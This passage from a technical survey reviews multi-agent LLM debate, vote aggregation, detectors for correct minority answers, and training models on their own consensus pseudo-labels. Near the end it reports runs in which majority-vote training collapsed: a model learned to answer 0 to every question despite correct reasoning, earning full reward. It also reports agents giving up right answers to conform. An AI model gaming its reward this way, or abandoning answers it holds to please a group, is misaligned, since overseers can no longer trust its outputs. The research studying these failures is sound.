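Kohli recommends caution when the effective number is less than half the number of agents. That happens when the correlation is above 0.5 for three agents, or above 0.125 for nine. A large group can therefore fail this test and still have a higher effective number than a small group that passes. The labelled sample can also help choose the aggregation rule. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to pick among four rules using 100 labelled examples from each new dataset, and it picked plain majority voting on all eight datasets of factual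 claims.

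## Keeping a correct minority answer from being voted down

A group can lose a correct minority answer in two ways. Suppose one of three agents has the right answer. The other two may outvote it, or it may read their solutions and switch to their answer, leaving the group unanimous and wrong. A better rule, such as a vote weighted by accuracy, could still pick an outvoted answer. But if the agent switches, the right answer is missing from the final round, and a designer can recover it only by keeping the agents' first answers.

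Majorities often outvote a correct agent. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. After two rounds, the agents were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. This share was lowest on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to (14%), and highest on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (47%). Majority voting scored 74.3% overall, while always picking the right side of a split would have scored 84.3%.

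### Majorities and minorities in logic puzzles

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied how agents' positions change during a debate. They used puzzles in which every player is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents have to work out all the roles from the players' statements and a hint, such as "there is exactly one spy".

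1. Three agents each assign a role to every player without seeing the others' solutions.
2. They discuss one player at a time. Each agent states whom it agrees with and why, and then revises its whole solution.
3. After the last player, the agents submit final solutions, and a program takes a majority vote on each player's role. Another model breaks ties.

Agents that started in a correct majority were still right after the discussion more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended up right much less often, in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini, and as few as 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A correct minority therefore had little chance of persuading weak agents. Agents in the minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one, which Wu et al. interpret as a bias towards the agents' initial positions. The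 3.6% figure covers agents that started out wrong, although He et al. cite it as a sign that agents abandon correct judgments.

The vote also lost correct solutions. Before the debate, the average agent solved 35.3% of the four-player puzzles, but the vote solved only 17.3%, probably because two weaker agents often outvoted a strong one. After the debate, the average agent solved 77.1% and the vote 69.3%. The study had no control group in which agents revised their answers alone the same number of times, so some of these gains may not come from the debate.

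Team composition mattered more than debate format. Teams of three different strong models did best, though only modestly better than three copies of one strong model. Teams of weak agents gained almost nothing from a different order of discussion, a second pass or seeing each other's confidence. Adding a fourth agent raised accuracy, but that agent was always the strongest model available, so the gain could have come from the larger group or from that model's ability.

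Agents that followed sound arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. Part of this relationship is built into the ratings, because the model that rated the arguments had the correct solution in its prompt and its instructions tied the highest rating to a correct decision.

### Why agents give up a right answer

An agent that changes its answer during a debate may have conformed, been persuaded, or reconsidered on its own. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o. Whenever the copies disagreed on a question from MMLU-Pro, each answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

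Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. When they kept an answer alone, they switched to another agent's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing only the other agents' answers. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, so conformity did slightly more good than harm here.

In a test where the experimenters chose the answers of an agent's four peers, the agent was much more likely to be right when more of its peers were right. It was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

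How easily agents give in also depends on the model and the prompt. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models on facts that each of them knew, asking them to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B switched to it in 8% of cases, Gemma-4-E4B in 25%, Qwen3.6-27B in 39% and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%, although Llama's prompt had a different format. When Qwen3.5-4B could not see its first answer, it switched in 89% of cases. Keeping an agent's first answer in its prompt is therefore a simple safeguard, at least for some models.

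Ni and Zou also decoded the models' internal activations as they gave their second answer, looking for the intermediate fact that nobody had stated, in this case Spain. In Qwen3.5-4B agents that had given in, this fact was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated entity. The difference was 22 to 24 points for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, and only 3 for Llama. This suggests that an agent can vote with the majority while still representing a fact that supports its original answer, though it doesn't prove that the agents still believed the answer was Madrid.

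Having one ally protects small models much less than it protects people. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong answer from a group of seven peers, and varied how many of the seven were allies who gave the right answer. Models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time without an ally, 29.2% with one and 25.2% with two. The rate fell to 3.5% only with four allies, when most of the peers were right. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time without an ally, and less often with each ally added.

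### Facts that only one agent has

An agent that alone has all the decisive information starts out as a minority of one with the right answer, and it faces the pressures described above. The problem is harder when several agents each hold one piece of the information. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option and only the pooled private facts reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups discuss shared facts much more than facts that only one member knows.

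Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 tasks of this kind for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one, four agents must choose where to send people during a disaster. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam is about to release water. The remaining two hold facts that rule out the tunnel to East Town. Together, these facts leave North Hill as the only safe choice.

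Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem. On three of the tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were correct 23.3% of the time after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Larger groups gained less: discussion raised accuracy by 35 points with three agents and by less than one point with seven. A different voting rule couldn't have helped much either, because few agents had the right answer before the discussion.

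The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in its first message, which raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This makes messages longer, which may be impractical when each agent has thousands of documents.

A protocol that uses less computation has two rounds in which each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarizes the best evidence and votes. This raised accuracy to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini. Both comparisons may overstate the gains, because Gemini started at 17.3%, far below the 55.0% it scored on the whole benchmark.

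### Keeping disagreement alive until the vote

A designer can also tell an agent to dissent, but the effect depends heavily on the model. When Li and colleagues gave one of four agents an adversarial role, GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Hao and colleagues instead tried making agents harder to sway regardless of which answer was right. This suppressed helpful and harmful switches alike, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

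The trade-off between consensus and diversity is clearest when agents have to act in a changing environment. In Wu and Ito's drone simulation, agents discussed the situation and then each decided alone. Coverage of disaster zones was below 80% when all drones chose the same cell, peaked when they were on average 2 to 3.5 grid steps from the most popular cell, and fell when they spread out further. Giving the drones different roles, such as medical or logistics, also helped. Average coverage was 95.2% with different roles and discussion, 89.2% without different roles, and 84.3% without discussion.

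Drones that held an explicit vote all went to the same cell and covered only 67.9%, compared with 75.4% when they chose cells at random. A group can't spread out on a question with one right answer, but a designer can still keep the agents' roles and first answers separate during the discussion and combine the answers only at the end.

### When overturning a majority pays

If agents still disagree when they vote, a detector may identify some of the cases in which the minority is right. Suppose the agents split on 100 questions, and the majority is right on 60, the minority on 25 and neither on 15. A detector that identifies half of the correct minorities gains 12.5 right answers on average. If it also overturns 10% of the correct majorities, it loses 6, for a net gain of 6.5. The other 15 questions don't affect the total, because both answers are wrong.

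More generally, let the majority be right in a share *p* of the splits and the minority in a share *q*. If the detector catches a share *c* of the correct minorities and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct majorities, the gain is

*qc* − *pf*.

The detector breaks even when *f* = *qc*/*p*, which is 12.5/60, or about 21%, in this example. The gain applies only to split questions, so if the agents split on 39% of all questions, as in the debates of He and colleagues, a gain of 6.5 points on those questions is a gain of 2.5 points overall.

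The same detector can help on one benchmark and do harm on another. A detector that catches half of the correct minority answers and wrongly overturns 10% of the correct majority answers raises accuracy on split votes by 18.2 points if the minority is right in 47% of them and the majority in the rest. If the minority is right in only 14%, the detector lowers accuracy by 1.6 points. A designer therefore needs to know how often minorities are right on the questions the system will face.

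### Minority Sentinel

Minority Sentinel, the detector that He and colleagues propose, judges the debate mostly by how the agents behaved:

1. Three different models answer alone and then debate for two rounds. Each must state whether it changed its answer and why.
2. If they end in a two-to-one split, a program computes 22 features of the debate. Ten describe behaviour, such as whether the minority held its position or introduced new arguments, and four describe the votes. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which assesses the reasoning without seeing the correct answer.
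3. A set of decision trees, trained on splits with known answers, estimates the probability that the minority is right.
4. The program overturns the vote if this probability exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 0.60 for GSM8K to 0.94 for WinoGrande.

The table compares it with asking GPT-4o to read the debate and choose a side. The evaluation counts the majority as right whenever the minority was wrong, although both can be wrong on a question with several options.

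| | Correct minorities restored | Correct majorities overturned | Break-even rate of wrongful overturning | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Sentinel | 39 of 175 (22.3%) | 9 of 511 (1.8%) | 7.6% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 of 175 (40.0%) | 94 of 511 (18.4%) | 13.7% | −1.4 points |
| Always side with the minority | 175 of 175 | 511 of 511 | 34.2% | −19.2 points |

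GPT-4o restored more correct minority answers but overturned too many correct majority answers. Minority Sentinel did better because it intervened rarely, but it recovered only about a sixth of the ten points available.

Even this gain is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose each benchmark's threshold using the same predictions on which they measured the gain. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was at most 1.1 points. The largest gain, 8.0 points, was on GSM8K, where all 11 overturned majority answers were wrong. But the sample of GSM8K questions may be unusual, because the majority scored only 70.8% on it, while copies of a small Qwen model scored 93.7% by voting in tests by Choi and colleagues.

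The method also requires a full debate, an extra GPT-4o call for every split, and labelled splits for training. Without the GPT-4o features, the gain is 1.4 points, so a designer can skip those calls and lose little of the gain.

### A model that reads every solution

A detector can only choose between answers that the agents have given. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, instead trained a model called AggLM to read all the solutions and write a new one:

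1. Qwen3-1.7B writes 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and a program divides them into sets of eight.
2. The program keeps every set in which the most common answer is wrong, and adds half as many sets in which it is right.
3. Another copy of the model reads the problem and a set of eight solutions, and writes a final solution. It can pick one, correct a mistake or combine steps from several.
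4. GRPO updates the model, with rewards based on an answer key.

The tests used four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The table shows the average over the four.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution | 33.0% |
| Majority vote among eight | 42.4% |
| Untrained model that reads all eight | 41.5% |
| AggLM | 46.5% |
| At least one of the eight is right | 54.7% |

AggLM improved on voting most when the largest group of matching answers was small, and it did about as well as voting when most solutions agreed. It also raised the average from 65.3% to 68.9% when given solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, which were not part of its training. On one geometry problem, AggLM combined parts of eight wrong solutions into the correct answer, which no vote could have done.

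The model needs practice both in choosing correct minority answers and in keeping correct majority answers. A model trained only on sets with a wrong majority averaged 41.7%, slightly worse than voting, while one trained on all the sets averaged 43.0%.

AggLM writes 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per problem, about a third of the length of one solution, so it adds only about 4% to the text generated for eight solutions. Training is more demanding, requiring about 446,000 examples and an answer key for every problem. The results cover only mathematics, where checking a final answer is easy.

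### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that can pick a minority answer without an answer key. Each participant answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than the group predicted. Suppose 65% of participants say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the group predicted that 75% would. "No" gets 35% instead of the predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no", which is right because the capital is Harrisburg.

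The rule works because people who know the right answer often also know that others will get it wrong. Suppose 85% of the group would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would say yes if it weren't. The participants know both rates but not which one applies, so each predicts a number in between, depending on how likely they think it is that Philadelphia is the capital. If the average prediction is, for example, 75%, the actual share of yes answers will be above it when the true answer is yes and below it when the true answer is no.

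This argument relies on several assumptions:

- Participants agree on how votes depend on the truth, and differ only in their private evidence.
- An answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong.
- Participants report their answers and predictions honestly.
- The group is large enough for the actual shares to be close to the expected ones.

Copies of one language model meet these assumptions poorly. They may agree on how votes depend on the truth, but they have little private evidence. One copy may answer "no" only because a different token was sampled, not because it has information the others lack. Its prediction of the other copies' answers may also be wrong. If all the copies share a false belief, there is no informed minority for the rule to find.

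The rule is also less reliable in small groups. Suppose the right answer is yes and each of three agents independently says yes with probability 0.85. At least one will say no 39% of the time. The share of yes answers is then at most 67%, below a predicted share of 75%, so the rule wrongly picks no. With 100 agents, the rule makes this mistake less than 1% of the time.

Different models with different tools or documents fit the assumptions better, because their disagreements can reflect differences in evidence. Ai and colleagues argue that traditional rules of this kind can still fail with language models. They propose a variant called Inverse Surprising Popularity, which uses correlations between the models' answers, and prove that it has an advantage over majority voting in their theoretical model.

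## Training the agents on their own consensus

Programs learned from each other's answers long before language models existed. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified web pages with two learners. One read the words on a page, and the other read the words in links pointing to it. Both started from a few labelled pages, and each then labelled new pages for the other to train on. This works best if either source of words is enough to classify a page and the two learners make independent mistakes. Copies of one language model that read the same question don't have separate sources of information like these.

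A related method learns only where two models disagree. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.8 in each of 100 cases and another gives it 0.5. The share of cases where the event happens can't match both, so at least one model is wrong about these cases, and the method in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) corrects it. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) proves that each correction lowers the model's error by a minimum amount, so the process has to end. But someone must know the outcomes to tell which model is wrong.

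### The training loop

Training on consensus doesn't use known outcomes:

1. One model writes several solutions to a question, or several agents debate it.
2. A program takes the majority answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution *i* with that answer gets a reward *rᵢ* of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
4. A training algorithm makes the rewarded solutions more likely.
5. The updated model continues with the next questions. In some versions it also votes again, so the pseudo-labels change as it learns.

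With GRPO, the training signal for each solution, called its advantage, is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*)/*s*,

where *r̄* is the average reward for the question and *s* the standard deviation. If eight samples split five to three, *r̄* is 0.625 and *s* is 0.484. The five majority solutions get +0.77 each and the other three get −1.29.

| Solutions with the majority answer | Advantage of each | Advantage of each other solution |
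|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

An answer that wins with only two votes therefore gets the largest push per solution, although it has the least support. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) deals with this by accepting a majority answer as a positive label only if the vote meets a strict standard. It also uses negative labels, which mark answers the model should avoid.

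### One model that votes with itself

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method by Zuo and colleagues, one model generates all the solutions. To save computation, TTRL trains the model on only 32 of the 64 solutions counted in the vote. The model trains on the same questions it is later tested on, without seeing the correct answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and GPQA Diamond before and after training.

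| | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did almost as well as a copy trained with the answer key. The gains on science questions were much smaller, and this model got slightly worse at them.

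A model can also become more accurate than the majority vote it started with. On AMC, a set of competition problems, single answers from the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model were more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote by over 20 percentage points. The model couldn't have achieved this by learning to repeat the original majority answers, so the majority must have moved from a wrong answer to the right one on some questions.

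Part of the gain probably comes from the model finishing more of its solutions within the token limit, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many may never have reached a final answer. After training, it solved 71.2% of these problems, using 624 tokens on average. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

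The method also depends on its settings. In two failed attempts on AIME 2024, with an unsuitable temperature or batch size, the model's outputs stayed highly unpredictable throughout training.

Later methods such as *TTVS* (2026) use the same reward, and *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most of these methods still rely on how often each answer occurs. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by too few samples from errors that more samples can't fix.

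### Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment

Samanta and colleagues instead take the pseudo-label from a debate. In their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), three copies of a model debate for two rounds, and the second-round vote splits their solutions into a majority and a minority. The model trains on these solutions together with the prompts that produced them, which include the other agents' first solutions.

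They compared four training objectives:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the majority solutions and ignores the minority ones.
- GRPO has the model write new solutions and rewards those that match the debate's majority answer.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) pairs each majority solution with each minority solution and teaches the model to prefer the majority one.
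- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also favours majority solutions over minority ones, but doesn't need pairs.

For each pair, DPO minimizes the loss

−ln σ(β[ln *q*₊ − ln *q*₋]), with σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *q*₊ is the majority solution's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model, and *q*₋ is the same ratio for the minority solution. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.693. If the majority solution becomes twice as likely and the minority solution half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1, the value used in most of the experiments. A two-to-one vote provides two pairs, and a unanimous vote provides none. KTO can still use the solutions from a unanimous vote.

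The experiments used one Qwen, one Phi and two Llama models, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 1,500 questions from one benchmark and was tested on 500 others. The benchmarks were MATH, GSM8K and MathQA (a set of multiple-choice word problems). The table shows the accuracy of the final vote after debate.

| | Llama-8B on MATH | Average over four models and three benchmarks |
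|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 34.1% | 47.8% |
| GRPO | 45.9% | 55.8% |
| KTO | 53.9% | 59.0% |
| DPO | 59.7% | 59.2% |

Learning from the contrast between the majority and the minority worked much better than imitating the majority. Imitation lowered accuracy in five of the twelve cases. The best objective depended on the model. KTO did best with the two smallest models and DPO with Llama-8B, while GRPO did best with Phi on two of the three benchmarks.

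The agents also improved when they worked alone. Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH without debate rose from 22.9% to 46.0% with DPO. Repeating the cycle of debate and training added little. In a separate experiment, Llama-8B's debate score on MATH was 58.2% after one cycle, 60.4% after two and 59.8% after three.

### The 256-token limit

The starting scores are low partly because Samanta and colleagues limited every response to 256 tokens, to reduce the computation needed to train several agents. Many untrained models reached this limit before giving an answer. An unfinished solution can't match the majority answer, so training discourages it and teaches the model to be brief. The next table shows how three trained models scored with a higher limit at test time.

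| Single answers, before → after training | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B on MathQA | 29.1% → 45.8% | 45.8% → 60.8% |
| Qwen-2B on MATH | 11.6% → 26.8% | 38.9% → 45.2% |
| Qwen-2B on GSM8K | 25.9% → 52.7% | 48.9% → 71.3% |

Raising the limit without training added 17 to 27 points, about as much as training did under the short limit. Training still helped with the longer limit, but its gain on MATH shrank from 15 points to 6. In another test, with 512 tokens, a Llama-3B model trained on all three benchmarks did no better on GSM8K than the untrained one (76.6% against 76.8%). These checks covered only the two smallest models, so it is unclear how much of Llama-8B's rise from 32.8% to 59.7% would remain with a longer limit.

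Samanta and colleagues estimate that 69% to 100% of the improvement comes from better reasoning rather than from finishing more answers. For Llama-3B on MATH, they attribute only 0.2 points of the improvement to finishing more answers. That is hard to reconcile with their own result that the untrained model's score rose from 32.0% with 256 tokens to 60.8% with 512.

Some of the reported gains on other benchmarks also start from scores far below chance. Qwen-2B's accuracy on GPQA rose by 16.3 points, from 0.4% to 16.7%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

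Samanta and colleagues name three limitations. The model must already be able to solve some of the problems, training may amplify its existing biases, and nothing checks the intermediate steps of a solution. Qwen-2B illustrates the first limitation, since it solved none of the AMC problems within 256 tokens, either before or after training on the other benchmarks.

### Labels from a vote, a debate or an answer key

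To test whether the debate was necessary, Samanta and colleagues also trained models on the majority answer from the first round, when the agents had not yet read each other's solutions. The table shows the average gain in single-agent accuracy across four models on MATH and GSM8K.

| Source of the labels | Objective | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| First-round vote | GRPO | +3.8 points |
| First-round vote | DPO | +5.7 points |
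| Vote after debate | DPO | +13.3 points |

The two DPO versions are the fairer comparison because they use the same objective. The GRPO version resembles TTRL, but its labels came from three answers rather than 64. Its results ranged from a gain of 24.5 points to a loss of 22.3.

It isn't clear why debate helped so much. Llama-8B's solutions to MATH problems were no more accurate after the exchange (22.5%) than before it (22.9%), yet training on the debate raised its accuracy by 17 points, compared with 4 points from training on the first-round vote. Including the other agents' solutions in the training prompts doesn't explain the difference either, since leaving them out barely affected agents working alone and lowered the average score after debate by only about one point.

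Training on majority answers from debate also worked about as well as training on correct answers from an answer key. With DPO, Llama-8B reached 60.8% on MATH in debate after training on majority answers and 61.8% after training on correct ones. One likely reason is that unfinished solutions are rejected in both cases, so the model learns to finish either way. In some tests, training on correct answers did far worse. With KTO, Llama-3B's score on MATH fell from 37.8% to 15.8% with correct answers but rose to 51.8% with majority answers. The drop more likely reflects unstable training than harm from correct labels.

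Majority answers were also a better basis for choosing pairs than the model's own confidence. In 742 debates, 68.0% of majority solutions were right, compared with 28.1% of minority solutions. When Samanta and colleagues instead sorted solutions by the probability the model gave them, 51.5% of the more probable solutions were right, compared with 33.2% of the less probable ones.

### Identical or specialised agents

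In MACA, the agents are copies of one model and learn from the same kind of data. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, give each agent its own role and training set:

1. Three generators answer a question. Three critics then read summaries of the answers and write revised ones, and the majority of the revised answers becomes the pseudo-label.
2. Each generator learns to imitate those of its own answers that match the pseudo-label.
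3. Each critic learns from debates in which its final answer matched the pseudo-label. Some of these start with a different answer, so the critic practises correcting mistakes as well as keeping right answers.
4. The trained agents debate again and produce the data for the next cycle.

The table shows accuracy on the three easier levels of MATH after one cycle with 500 training questions. All three columns include a debate at the end.

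| | Untrained | One model trained and copied | Specialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 4B | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 51.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

Imitating the majority raised identical agents' scores by only 1 to 3 points, which fits the weak results for imitation in MACA. Specialisation added another 2 to 5 points. Most of these scores have a standard error of about 2 points, so any one difference could be chance, but all four go in the same direction. Training the generators but not the critics lowered the specialised agents' scores by 2 to 10 points.

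The advantage grew with more cycles. After five cycles, specialised agents reached 66.0% with Phi-3 and 28.2% with Mistral, while a single trained model stopped improving after one cycle and then got worse. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity, because the single model's responses became more alike while the specialised agents' did not.

The drawback is that a designer has to train and run six models instead of one. The experiments with open models needed four high-end graphics processors, and running the trained agents took 12 to 24 hours. None of these experiments combined specialised roles with learning from minority solutions, so it is unknown whether the two gains would add up.

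### Consensus as a filter for advice

Reinforcement learners that aren't language models can use consensus to decide whose advice to follow. In *CCKS*, Zu, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained groups of agents to play the strategy game StarCraft II and simulated football. Each agent sees only part of the game and estimates the value of each possible action. Advice from an experienced agent can mislead one in a different situation.

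A small neural network therefore turns each agent's observation into a list of numbers that describes the overall situation. Training brings the agents' lists as close together as possible. Here, consensus means this shared picture of the game, not an agreed answer. Advice then works as follows:

1. An agent sends the others its observation, its list and a summary of its value estimates.
2. Another agent replies only if it has met this observation before, is at least as certain about what to do, and has a value estimate within the first agent's range. Its reply gives the probability with which it would take each action.
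3. The first agent weights each adviser in proportion to e^(−*dH*), where *d* is the distance between their lists and *H* the adviser's uncertainty. Two advisers with *H* = 1 and distances of 0.5 and 2 get weights of 0.82 and 0.18.
4. The weighted advice gives each action a score. If the agent picks one of the lowest-scoring actions, it draws once more. The score also adds a small bonus or penalty to its reward.

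A weakness of the formula is that a completely certain adviser (*H* = 0) gets the largest possible weight, no matter how different its situation is.

Zu and colleagues report that, averaged over five runs, their agents learned faster and achieved better final results in both games than agents trained with four other methods. Removing either the consensus network or the second draw made the results worse. Having the agents reconsider more of their actions sped up early learning, but too much reconsidering lowered their final performance because they explored less. The consensus network also requires extra computation, and the agents' messages get longer as the number of possible actions grows.

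These agents still receive rewards from the game, unlike a model trained only on majority answers. Bad advice can slow them down, but losing a match gives them evidence against it.

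## How training on consensus amplifies shared errors

A model that trains on its own majority answers can become more confident in a mistake, because each update makes the majority answer more common in the next vote. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in 60% of its samples and the right answer in the other 40%. The wrong answer wins the vote and becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training rewards. A simple exponential update with a step of 0.5 multiplies the probability of that answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and rescales both probabilities to sum to 1. The wrong answer's probability in the next vote is then 0.6 × 1.65/(0.6 × 1.65 + 0.4) = 0.71.

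| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Chance that at least one of 16 samples is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | over 99% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% | over 99% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 97% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% | 89% |
| 6 | 97% | 3% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 7% |

After ten rounds, even training with an answer key would rarely help, because it can only reward a correct solution if the model produces one. GRPO also stops correcting the model once all its samples give the same answer.

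If the right answer had started at 60%, the same update would have improved accuracy. The update makes the leading answer more likely, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often that answer is wrong.

### Two sources of wrong labels

A pseudo-label can be wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because the samples happened to favour a less likely one. Wang and colleagues separate these cases for questions with two possible answers. Let *B* be 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *V* be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the most likely answer. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is

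*U* = *B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*.

The label differs from the most likely answer only because of chance in sampling. It is therefore right with probability *V* if the most likely answer is right, and with probability 1 − *V* if that answer is wrong.

More samples reduce *V*. If each sample is right with probability *p*, then *V* is at most e^(−2*m*(*p* − 1/2)²) for *m* samples. With 65 samples and *p* at 40% or 60%, the bound is e^(−1.3), or 27%. So the majority is wrong at least 73% of the time when *p* is 40%, and at most 27% of the time when *p* is 60%. The exact probabilities are closer to 100% and 0%.

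| Chance that one sample is right | Majority wrong, 3 samples | 11 samples | 65 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 25% | 5% |
| 40% | 65% | 75% | 95% |

More samples make the labels worse on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. If this is true of 30% of questions, the share of wrong labels approaches 30% as the number of samples grows. Adding copies of the same model has the same effect. Adding different models can change which answer is most common, but only if they don't share the error.

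Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 samples per question on the AMC problems and found that more samples gave steadier labels and progress, as the formula predicts. They also point out that a model generally can't detect its own wrong majorities without outside evidence, because a confident vote looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Runs that collapsed

Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that models trained on majority votes can improve and later collapse. But Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, estimate from a chart of those runs' final scores that three of four models ended with 76% to 100% of the gain from training on correct labels. The fourth, Qwen3-14B-Base, rose from 52% to 71% on MATH-500, compared with 86.5% when trained on correct labels.

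A run by Wang and colleagues shows the feedback loop most clearly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The model solved only 0.8% of these problems before training, so almost every majority vote rewarded a wrong answer. During training, the share of samples that gave the most common answer rose steadily towards one, while almost none of the pseudo-labels were right, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

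A model can lose much of its accuracy even without a low starting score. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, the same model fell from 39.5% to 10.9% after training with TTRL. Most of these questions have ten options, so 10.9% is about what a model would score by always choosing the same letter. The model may have learned to do that, but this is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't report which letters it chose. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model, improved from 72.4% to 76.1% on the same questions.

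In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with rewards from majority votes. Its accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as the model learned to answer 0 to every question. In one example from step 846, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sugar should be dissolved in 100 grams of water, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another from the same step, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All the samples agreed, so each solution earned the full reward.

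This is the useless equilibrium of rewarding agents for matching answers, and training can reach it without any agent planning it. If 0 wins the vote on a few questions, the update can make 0 more likely on others too, and it then wins more votes. The correct reasoning in these examples shows that the model could still solve the problems. Training had made it give final answers that didn't follow from its reasoning, so comparing the two would have caught the failure.

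Among the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, kept improving when trained on majority votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward went up.

### Why unrelated errors cancel

These collapses make it surprising that training on majority votes often works well. In Wilson and colleagues' training run, the majority answer was right on only 34% of the questions in the first batch, yet the model improved. They attribute this to a wrong label having little effect on its own question.

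The exponential update above treats each question separately, but in real training all questions share the same parameters. For each question, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list of small parameter changes that would make the rewarded solutions more likely. It then adds up the gradients in a batch and changes the parameters once. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer but at least one right solution. The combined update still made right solutions more likely on 82% of these, according to a calculation that holds for small steps.

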